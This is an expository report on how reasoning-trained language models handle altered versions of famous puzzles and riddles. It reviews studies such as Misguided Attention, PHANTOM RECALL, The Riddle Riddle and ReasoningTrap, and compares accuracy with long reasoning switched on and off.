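# Reasoning-trained language models on altered puzzles and perturbed problems

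## What altered puzzles test and what reasoning training changes

An altered puzzle is a well-known puzzle with a small edit that changes its correct answer. Researchers use these puzzles to test whether a language model works from the question as written or from its memory of the original. The typical mistake is to give the original puzzle's answer. The question has become more interesting since late 2024 because companies now sell models that write out long reasoning before they answer, which seems to give the models ample opportunity to notice the edit.

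### One puzzle, altered

In the Monty Hall problem, a player faces three doors, one with a car behind it and two with goats, and picks Door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must then open another door that hides a goat. He opens Door 3 and offers a switch to Door 2. The player should accept. If the car is behind Door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors and would have picked Door 3 half the time. If the car is behind Door 2, he had to open Door 3. The second case is therefore twice as likely as the first, so Door 2 hides the car with probability 2/3.

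*Misguided Attention*, a public collection of altered puzzles by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), includes a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the host opens Door 1, the door the player chose, and reveals a goat. The player then picks Door 3, and the host offers a switch to Door 2. Switching gains nothing, because the host was as likely to open Door 1 with the car behind Door 2 as with the car behind Door 3, and each door therefore has probability 1/2. In the original, switching wins with probability 2/3 only because the host has to avoid the player's door. Here he opened the player's first choice before the player made the second, so neither pick limited which door he could open.

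A model that recommends switching because it doubles the chance of winning has given the familiar answer. But switching does not hurt the player in this puzzle, so the model's reason is wrong while its decision is harmless. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, wrote a version in which switching is the wrong decision. The three doors hide a "golden" sheep, an ordinary sheep and a car. The player wants the golden sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep. He was certain to do so if the player's door hides the golden sheep, but had only a 1/2 chance of doing so if it hides the car. The player's door therefore has a 2/3 probability of hiding the golden sheep, and the right answer is to stay. Avena and colleagues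 ran eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each with and without written reasoning, and several answered "switch".

### How a model comes to hold a puzzle

A language model picks up famous puzzles while learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, books, Wikipedia and news. Each famous puzzle appears many times in that text, nearly always followed by the same solution, so a model predicts well by continuing the puzzle with that solution.

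Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested for this memory directly. They gave nine models the first 40% of each of thirty riddles and asked for the rest word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost verbatim. The researchers also wrote an altered version of each riddle. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days later. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). This is a correlation, but the opposite effects are hard to explain by some riddles being easier than others. All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran without long reasoning, so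 the study doesn't show how such reasoning would affect the results.

### How training produces long reasoning

A chain of reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It can help because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use earlier results in later steps. At first, people prompted models to write these steps with phrases like "Let's think step by step". Newer models write them without being asked because they were trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a rule scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

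DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published one such recipe in detail. For its experimental model R1-Zero the company started from a model that had learned to predict text and set it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A response earned a reward if its final answer was right (or, for code, if it passed the test cases) and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between prescribed markers. The training then compared each response with the other fifteen:

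A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of response i and A_i is its "advantage". Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits that keep each update small. Suppose four of the sixteen responses are right and all keep to the format. If a right response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, their rewards are equal and the question makes no response more or less probable.

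R1-Zero's accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, but its reasoning still grew from hundreds of tokens into the thousands during training. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in passages where the model went back over its work. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

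Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct. Testers usually estimate it by sampling several responses to each question, marking each one, and averaging the results. A model may answer many questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so a pass@1 of 77.9% does not mean that it always solves the same 78 questions in a hundred. When DeepSeek-AI instead took the most common answer among several responses, the score was 86.7%.

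DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for general use, went through further stages, including training on readable worked examples and on human preferences. Its training data included Zebra-style logic puzzles, in which a solver deduces who owns what from a list of clues. A correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model derived or remembered it, and some explanations of the failures on altered puzzles start from that fact.

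This report uses "reasoning-trained model" to mean a language model that has had reinforcement learning of this sort and writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Some of these models can run with the reasoning on or off, and "thinking mode" is the setting that turns it on. The text of the reasoning is called the "reasoning trace". Some providers show it in full, some summarise it and some hide it.

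### Kinds of alteration and what an error reveals

A familiar question can be edited in quite different ways, and what a wrong answer means depends on the edit. Most of the examples below come from *Misguided Attention* or from *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), for which Malek, Ge and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. Puzzles altered in this way are called trivialised puzzles.

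| What the edit does | Example | Familiar answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivialises the puzzle | When two chameleons of different colours meet, both take the third colour. The counts change from 13, 15 and 17 to 15, 15 and 17. Can all end up one colour? | No | Yes: the two groups of 15 pair off |
| Inverts the goal | Monty Hall with two cars and one donkey; the host reveals a car, and the player wants the other | Switch | Stay |
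| Changes the numbers | 50 machines (not 5) make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Adds an irrelevant clause | A sum about apples gains a sentence on how generous one of the people is | The original's, still correct | Unchanged |
| Removes the solution | Measure 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug | A series of pourings | Impossible: only multiples of 6 are reachable |
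| Scrambles the format | Random strings of 20 characters replace the single-letter names in a logic formula | The original's, still correct | Unchanged |

A trivialised puzzle is too easy for difficulty to explain a wrong answer. If a model says the chameleons cannot all match, the most obvious explanation is that it is recalling the original puzzle, but it may also be unable to handle this kind of problem at all. To separate the two, Malek and colleagues wrote context-shifted versions of 64 puzzles, which keep the logic but change the setting. The chameleons become 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and any two rivals who meet convert to the third club. A model that solves the football version but fails the chameleon version can handle the logic, and fails because the puzzle resembles the original. The control is more reliable for totals than for single items, because changing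 the setting can itself make a question slightly easier or harder.

Grading only final answers can also credit a model for a correct answer that it reached by faulty reasoning. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning-trained model, correctly answered "yes" to the altered chameleon puzzle. It reused the original puzzle's impossibility proof with the new numbers, found that the proof no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour was possible. It never showed that this could be done by pairing off the two equal groups.

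Changed numbers make a cleaner test because the tester knows in advance what answer recall would produce. In the widgets puzzle, an answer of five minutes suggests that the model recalled the original, while 48 minutes suggests an arithmetic error. An inverted goal contrasts more sharply with the original puzzle but often leaves only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will pick the familiar one half the time, and a single response is weak evidence.

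Irrelevant clauses and format changes leave the correct answer unchanged, so there is no familiar wrong answer to fall back on. An error shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that it recalled a solution. These edits can also introduce other difficulties. Malek and colleagues noticed models abbreviating the random strings to single letters and making copying mistakes. On their deepest formulas, o1's accuracy fell from 75% with letters to 62% with random strings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, run without long reasoning, scored 82% on both. Switching from open questions to multiple choice can help a model, because a correct option on the page can suggest where to look. Avena and colleagues found lower accuracy when they removed the options. Edits like these, along with changed numbers, are the most common ones in perturbed benchmarks, which are test sets whose questions have been systematically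 changed, such as GSM-Symbolic for school mathematics.

If a jug puzzle is altered so that it has no solution and a model still confidently lists pouring steps, the model did not check whether the task was possible. The error does not necessarily mean that the model memorized the original puzzle. Questions in textbooks and tests almost always have answers, and a model in the habit of supplying one would make the same error on an unpublished puzzle.

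All of this assumes that the altered questions are clear, and some are not. Fascendini and colleagues found while marking that a few of their riddles and altered twins had a second valid answer, so they relaxed the scoring to accept it. They also gave the items to 100 people, who got 80.5% of the twins and 50.5% of the genuine riddles right. The models got 50.7% of the twins and 84.9% of the riddles right. The human result is the best evidence that most of the twins are fair questions.

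There remains the matter of where in the response things go wrong. A model may misread the changed condition, or it may register the condition and then proceed as if it were not there. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, reserve the name "reasoning rigidity" for the second failure, which they distinguish from inventing facts and from erratic reactions to small changes of wording. Their measure needs a visible trace. Another language model reads the first 15 paragraphs, together with the question and a reference solution, and judges whether the response has taken in the question's actual conditions. The share that has is the perception score, or p-score. Accuracy counted over those responses alone is p-pass@1:

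p-pass@1 = (sum of c_k × p_k) / (sum of p_k)

where c_k is 1 if response k is correct and p_k is 1 if the judge finds that it took in the conditions, and both are otherwise 0. Say that eight responses out of ten take in the edit and four of those eight are correct, while the other two are wrong. Pass@1 is 40%, the p-score 80% and p-pass@1 50%. Half of the responses that registered the change still failed, which a pass@1 of 40% would never reveal. The weak link is the judge, since a trace can mention a condition without using it properly, or use one without mentioning it.

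### The early collections and the hope placed in reasoning

The first systematic tests predate reasoning-trained models. In April 2024, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, Williams and Huckle put thirty questions to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Meta, none of which wrote long reasoning by default. Twelve questions were puzzles, mostly close copies of famous ones with the difficulty taken out. In their Monty Hall question, the host offers a swap without opening a door, but Claude 3 Opus named the Monty Hall problem and replied that switching is always better. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, with an average of 38%, compared with 86% for the 14 people who had taken the quiz. Those figures exaggerate how often models fail in general, because a question was included only if at least one model had failed it. Williams and Huckle blamed overfitting, meaning that the models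 had fitted their training text too closely and applied its solutions to questions that only looked the same.

*Misguided Attention* began that same May and grew through reader contributions, while the statistician Colin Fraser was posting similar failures on Twitter. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) later modelled a benchmark of 25 puzzles and 149 variants on Fraser's approach. By then many people expected reasoning to deal with the problem. This was sensible, because a model that answers immediately may commit to "switch" in its first word, while a long trace gives it room to set out the cases and catch the mistake. In the January 2025 version of the collection, cpldcpu reported steady improvement, above all since o1, and credited o1's internal reasoning with correcting earlier mistakes. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem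 with Multiturn conversations* (2025) reported that most models without such reasoning still struggled with many of the 2024 questions, and its only complaint about the reasoning models was that they took too long.

Reasoning helped, but models that used it still failed some later tests. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) used scientific calculations in which the textbook method no longer applies, and worked out beforehand what number each tempting shortcut would give. Switching reasoning on narrowed the shortfall for every model but did not eliminate it, and did not lead the models to check whether the usual method still applied. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations tested, including the strongest, returned exactly the predicted wrong number.

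## Accuracy on famous puzzles made easy

In one well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third reverses every third one, and so on to the hundredth. The ten lockers whose numbers are perfect squares end up open. Malek and colleagues make the puzzle easy by stopping after the second person. Half the lockers are then open, so the answer is 50, but a Gemini model still answered ten.

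Several teams have counted failures like this one. Reasoning-trained models generally fail less often than other models, but researchers choose the puzzles in a way that makes every model look worse than it would on a random sample of edited puzzles.

### How far accuracy falls

The people who trivialised puzzles for Malek and colleagues picked famous puzzles that language models readily solve, made minimal edits that left the answers obvious, and tried the results on large models. They edited a puzzle again if the models answered it correctly. The 97 originals are therefore puzzles that models could already solve, and the 97 altered versions are ones that at least some models got wrong. This procedure builds in an accuracy gap between the two sets.

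Four people marked the answers by hand, one to each answer, and settled ambiguous cases together. The team decided against using language models as judges because the ones it tried often rejected reasoning that departed from the original puzzle's solution, which is the mistake the test was meant to catch.

| Model | Long reasoning | Originals correct | Trivialised versions correct | Drop in points |
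|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| o1 | Yes | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Switched off | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | No | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
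| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |

(The paper's text puts the smallest and largest drops at 9.1 and 54 points, which doesn't match its own table. The drops here come from the table.)

All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the original puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 89% to 64% for the four reasoning-trained models and from 74% to 31% for the six others. Long reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, scored closer to o1 than to GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models had improved in other ways too.

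The table doesn't establish how Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 and R1 rank against each other. Each model answered each puzzle once, and with 97 puzzles a score near 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The selection procedure may also inflate the newest models' scores. The team was already collecting puzzles in October 2024, and if it tested its edits on the models available then, it kept the items those models failed. A later model with slightly different weaknesses would score higher on such a set without being more careful in general.

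### Removing the resemblance

The context-shifted versions show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from resemblance to the original puzzles. Malek and colleagues made these versions for the 64 puzzles whose answer is a number or a category. They had o1 and a Gemini Flash model retell the puzzles, then checked the logic themselves and corrected any errors.

| Model | Long reasoning | Originals | Trivialised versions | Context-shifted versions |
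|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | Yes | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Switched off | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | No | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better once the puzzles no longer resembled the famous ones, with gains from 5 points (o3) to 19 (GPT-4o). This is the best evidence in the study that the famous wording itself lowers accuracy.

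The size of the effect is less certain because the two sets of easy puzzles went through opposite filters. Trivialised puzzles stayed in the collection if large models failed them, while context-shifted ones stayed only if the model that wrote them could also solve them. If a model's answers varied randomly between attempts, puzzles chosen because models failed them would tend to go better on a second try, and puzzles chosen because a model solved them would start with an advantage. Some improvement would therefore appear even if resemblance to the originals played no part. But random errors would not repeatedly produce the same wrong answer, and when o3 and R1 erred on the trivialised puzzles, they usually gave the original's answer.

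On this subset, o3 did only slightly worse on the trivialised puzzles than on the context-shifted ones. It solved 47 of the 64 originals, 48 of the trivialised versions and 51 of the context-shifted ones.

That result seems inconsistent with o3's 13-point drop on the full set, and differences in marking may explain why. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only six of the 97 originals in the first table but eighteen of the 64 in the second. Since the 64 are a subset of the 97, the second set of scores must come from new responses or stricter marking, perhaps by a program that checked only for the exact answer. Readers can safely compare scores within a row of the second table, but not with scores in the first.

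In the second table, seven of the nine models scored lower on the retold puzzles, which are supposed to be obvious, than on the difficult originals. o1 scored 59% on the retold puzzles and 77% on the originals. A model that worked out every answer afresh should do better on the easy puzzles, so memory probably raises the scores on the originals. Some of the retold puzzles may also still be recognizable. The football version of the chameleon puzzle, for instance, is only lightly disguised.

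Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental reasoning model, scored 17 points lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash on the trivialised puzzles and 22 points lower on the retold ones.

### Newer and older models from the same company

*PHANTOM RECALL* allows a closer comparison because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took the models two at a time and counted the puzzles that both, only one or neither solved. They made the 149 variants, about six for each classic puzzle, by changing numbers, constraints or other details until the answer changed. Many variants are trivial, but some differ from the originals without being trivial. Three people marked the answers of six commercial models, which the paper pairs by company, with one "thinking" and one "non-thinking" model in each pair.

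| Pair ("thinking" model first) | First model correct | Second model correct | Both correct | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 89 (59.7%) | 44 (29.5%) | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 (58.4%) | 72 (48.3%) | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 (54.4%) | 69 (46.3%) | 44 | 37 | 25 | 43 |

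OpenAI's pair gives the most lopsided result. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. If long reasoning often led a model away from easy answers it would otherwise have given, GPT-4o should have solved more of the puzzles that o3 missed. But o3 is a newer model and differs from GPT-4o in its training data and much else besides the reinforcement learning, so the 30-point gap is at best an upper estimate of what the reasoning contributed. Isolating that contribution requires running one model with its reasoning on and off, as Jang and colleagues did.

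The other two pairs are less clear-cut. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 25 puzzles that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved, and solved 37 that the older model failed. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The labels in these pairs are also uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 can both run with or without long reasoning, and the paper assigns each to a column without giving the setting.

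Readers should be cautious about all these scores because Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with no long-reasoning mode, scored 49.7% on the same variants, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash and far above GPT-4o. The other four small open models scored between 22% and 32%. Qwen may be unusually good at altered puzzles, but the difference may also come from the marking, since a language model marked the open models' answers and people marked the commercial models' answers.

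### Disputed answers and missing human scores

The abstract of *PHANTOM RECALL* states that models do significantly worse than humans on the variants, but the paper contains no score for people solving them. Its "human accuracy" is the models' accuracy as judged by human markers. Malek and colleagues did not test their puzzles on a group of people either; they intended the answers to be obvious by common sense.

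The omission matters more for *PHANTOM RECALL*, because some of its answers are open to dispute. In one original puzzle, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. The chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all three ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is zero because ants all walking clockwise never meet. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, and one model's explanation interpreted the phrase as picking a direction at random. Many people would probably also suspect that the wording was a mistake.

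In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original, the lions haven't eaten for three years and must be dead. All three companies' models repeated the familiar answer, declaring the three-day lions dead or too weak to harm anyone. The official answer, however, is the first room, apparently because the question places the fires in a fireplace. A careful reader could easily reject that answer too. The question can reveal when a model is recalling the original answer, but a model that avoided recall might still get no credit. Fascendini and colleagues altered the same riddle more cleanly by making the first room empty.

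*Misguided Attention*, the public collection, has similar trouble with a few of its prompts, and cpldcpu acknowledges this for a puzzle about a surprise execution. The collection is more useful for the variety of its edits. The river-crossing puzzle appears in successively simpler forms. In the original, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across without leaving the wrong pair alone together. The first simplification asks only how to get the goat across. A later one removes the wolf and the cabbage, and the last states that the boat can carry both the man and his sheep. According to cpldcpu's notes, every model tested gave the full original solution to the first simplification. For the last, most still included needless return trips, and some raised concerns about what the sheep might eat.

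cpldcpu compares the behaviour to the Einstellung effect, a finding from psychology in which people who recognise a familiar kind of problem apply the routine they have learned even where it doesn't fit. So the tendency is not peculiar to machines, though the sheep would probably not trouble many people.

The notes mostly date from 2024 and refer to "most" or "all" models without separating out the reasoning-trained ones. cpldcpu also began scoring models on a subset of the prompts to track progress more precisely. Private users have since rerun the prompts on later models with their own code and settings. These reruns are weak evidence of a trend because changing the code or the selection of prompts can move a score as much as changing the model. Readers also tend to contribute prompts that have just fooled a model.

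### Riddles with the trick removed

The newest results on altered versions of famous questions come from Fascendini and colleagues, who tested models from as late as early 2026 on thirty riddles and an altered version of each. In one original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the last egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg. Each model answered each version of every riddle ten times, for 5,400 responses in all. A language model graded the responses against a list of accepted answers, and its grades closely matched those of a human who graded 240 of them.

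In nine out of ten wrong answers to a twin, the model had gone looking for a trick. The overall fall in accuracy, from about 85% on the riddles to 51% on the twins, conceals enormous differences between models, as these estimates show:

| Model | Riddles correct | Altered twins correct | Riddles completed almost verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 10% |
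| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1% | 53.4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 43% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy on the genuine riddles and the lowest on the twins. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, got twice as many twins right. Haiku had also memorised far fewer of the riddles, which fits the study's finding that memorising a riddle raises a model's accuracy on that riddle and lowers it on the twin.

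But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Opus and still solved nine in ten of the twins. It looked for a trick in only about 3% of its responses to the twins, compared with 78% for Opus. A model can evidently memorise the original riddle and still answer the question it was asked. It is much less clear why Gemini could do this.

One candidate explanation is long reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues say that no model had its thinking mode on, but this is doubtful for the two Gemini Pro models. They switched reasoning off only for Qwen3.5, because its long responses kept hitting a time limit, and left the other eight models on their default settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons by default, and both Malek and colleagues and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues class it as a thinking model. Gemini 3.1 Pro is its successor. Unless Google's defaults turned reasoning off, both models probably reasoned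 before they answered, even if the researchers didn't see the reasoning.

If both Gemini models used reasoning, their results on the riddles were quite different. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.3% of the twins right, about the same as GPT-4.1, which has no long-reasoning mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%. Reasoning alone would not explain the higher score, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had it too. The study therefore supports neither the claim that models fail on altered riddles only when they don't reason nor the opposite claim.

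The instructions may have lowered the other models' scores. They required one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for written reasoning. Many of the twins also keep the riddle's closing question, "How is that possible?", which people rarely ask about something ordinary. Fascendini and colleagues grant that expecting a trick may be rational for a model that has mostly seen such questions in riddles, but reply that the model has still failed to check whether this question needs one. People who saw the same wording solved most of the twins, so it is possible to read the question without being misled by the cue.

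### SimpleBench and the models of late 2026

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models with published scores on these collections. For models from the second half of 2026, the nearest evidence comes from SimpleBench, a related test. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduces its more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. They aren't altered copies of famous puzzles, so they usually have no single familiar answer for a model to repeat. But a model still gets them wrong if it answers a more typical question instead of the one asked.

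Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%, while o3 at its high setting scored 53.1% and GPT-4o 17.8%. Reasoning-trained models filled most of the top places, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 22.8% at its high setting, below the 27.0% that GPT-4.1 scored without long reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 1.5 points higher in thinking mode (46.4%) than without it (44.9%).

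That gap may be so small partly because the ordinary models also reason on this test. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, the standard prompt tells a model to think step by step before it answers. OpenAI's o-series models get a version without that instruction. The leaderboard therefore compares models prompted to write out steps with models trained to do so. The prompt also tells every model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", a mild warning against overly clever answers.

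SimpleBench scores kept rising in 2026. In June, Claude Fable took first place with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on new benchmark leaders. By 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's summary of the leaderboard. The leaderboard entry for Fable 5.1 doesn't give its reasoning setting.

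Two of these models now score above the human average of 83.7%. That average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so chance could shift it by several points, and the sample is too small to show that the models outperform people in general. The rise from 17.8% for GPT-4o to more than 86% is far too large to be due to chance, so the 2024 and 2025 scores on Unpuzzles and *PHANTOM RECALL* are a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would do on the same puzzles.

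## The same model with long reasoning on and off

In a May 2025 study, Jang and colleagues gave four models the same altered questions with thinking mode on and off, to separate the effect of long reasoning from other differences between models. The study also includes several pairs of separate models. Reasoning lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons, in the worst cases by more than half. This seems to contradict the studies in which reasoning-trained models did better.

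### How Jang and colleagues built ReasoningTrap

Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 questions, including 84 competition problems with an added condition: 34 from the AIME of 2022 to 2024 and 50 from the hardest level of MATH500, another set of competition mathematics. The team gave 220 original problems to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it for five versions of each with "completely unusual conditions" and a different answer. o4-mini, a reasoning-trained model, then solved each of the 1,100 versions and checked that it was consistent, solvable and different from the original. A person with mathematical training reviewed those that passed, and about one in thirteen of the 1,100 was kept. In one of the versions kept, z is a positive real number, but reasoning-trained models still treated it as the original's complex number of modulus 4.

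The other 80 questions are trivialised puzzles based on only ten ideas. In one, an attendant has to find a space for a car in an infinite parking garage that is partly full, whereas in the original the place is full and everyone has to move along. In another, the solver has to work out how a population of rabbits will grow when the first pair is permanently infertile. Where an edit left several reasonable answers, the team added a phrase such as "find the simplest valid solution".

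Each model answered each question 16 times. A program marked the mathematics by exact match, and a language model marked the puzzles.

Every ReasoningTrap prompt told the model to reason step by step, so the model could still write out some working in its answer with thinking mode off. ReasoningTrap therefore compares long reasoning before the answer with ordinary working inside it, and gives little evidence about models that answer at once. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning when told not to, treats a step-by-step prompt with thinking mode off as a way of bringing reasoning back. Its strictest setting starts the model's reply with "The answer is" and has the model finish the sentence.

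### What Qwen3-32B took in and what it answered

Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had a pass@1 of 67.7% on the puzzles with thinking off and 37.2% with thinking on. Jang and colleagues used the p-score and p-pass@1 to find out whether the model was misreading the questions.

With thinking off, the p-score (the share of responses judged to have taken in the conditions) was 84.2% and p-pass@1 (the accuracy within that group) was 74.3%. Multiplying them gives 62.6%, the share of all responses that took in the conditions and were also correct. Since 67.7% were correct in total, the remaining 5.1% were right even though the judge found no sign that they had taken in the conditions. With thinking on, the p-score was 96.3% and p-pass@1 38.3%, so 36.9% of responses were correct inside the group and only 0.3% outside it. Each mode produced 1,280 responses (80 questions, 16 times each), and the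 percentages convert to these counts:

| Qwen3-32B on the puzzles | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Took in the conditions, correct | 801 | 472 |
| Took in the conditions, wrong | 277 | 761 |
| Did not take them in, correct | 65 | 4 |
| Did not take them in, wrong | 137 | 43 |

With long reasoning on, wrong answers rose from 414 to 804, while responses that missed the conditions fell from 202 to 47. By this measure, the model detected the edit more often but still answered incorrectly.

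The measure is looser than its name suggests. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether any step in the response's first 15 paragraphs resembled any step of the reference solution, which isn't quite the same as understanding the question. The test also affects the two modes differently, because 15 paragraphs often cover all of a short response, including the final answer. A short response that goes wrong is therefore less likely to pass and may be excluded from the calculation, while a long trace can pass on its opening steps and go wrong fifty paragraphs later. This probably inflates the p-pass@1 of models with thinking off. Plain pass@1, which still fell by 30 points, doesn't use this judge, so it is the safer figure for comparing modes.

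### Pairs that share weights and pairs that do not

In four of the pairs, both runs use the same weights (the numbers set by training) and differ only in whether long reasoning is on. The other pairs compare a reasoning-trained model with a separate model from the same company.

| Pair | Same weights | Puzzles, pass@1 | Altered AIME, pass@1 | Altered MATH500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | Yes | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% |
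| Qwen3-235B, off → on | Yes | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | Yes | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | Yes | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | No | 30.2% → 38.4% | 45.8% → 42.5% | 40.9% → 34.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | No | 54.0% → 50.6% | 45.6% → 39.7% | 47.0% → 38.0% |
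| ChatGPT-4o → o3-mini | No | 58.6% → 39.2% | 33.8% → 22.8% | 38.0% → 38.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | No | 58.6% → 29.5% | 33.8% → 19.1% | 38.0% → 26.5% |

With the same weights, thinking lowered the score in all twelve comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. Claude lost a lot on the puzzles, and the two Qwen3 models lost a lot on everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost nothing on the puzzles, and both its losses and Claude's on the mathematics are within the margins of error. The same company trained both Qwen3 models as part of one family, so their results count as somewhat less than two independent findings.

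QwQ-32B scored eight points higher on the puzzles than its ordinary counterpart. It took in the conditions far more often (a p-score of 97.7% against 73.0%) and was about as accurate when it did (a p-pass@1 of 39.1% against 40.9%). Jang and colleagues emphasise p-pass@1, so the pair looks like another small loss in their discussion.

The OpenAI pairs are the weakest evidence. OpenAI hasn't said how its small models o3-mini and o4-mini are related to ChatGPT-4o. The o4-mini scores are also identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for its lowest reasoning effort. At medium effort, o4-mini scored 37.5% on MATH500, level with ChatGPT-4o. OpenAI also hides the reasoning traces, so the judge presumably saw only the final responses, which may be the only reason it gave o3-mini and o4-mini low p-scores on the puzzles (62.5% and 39.8%). QwQ, R1 and the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, whose traces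 are visible, all got more than 96%.

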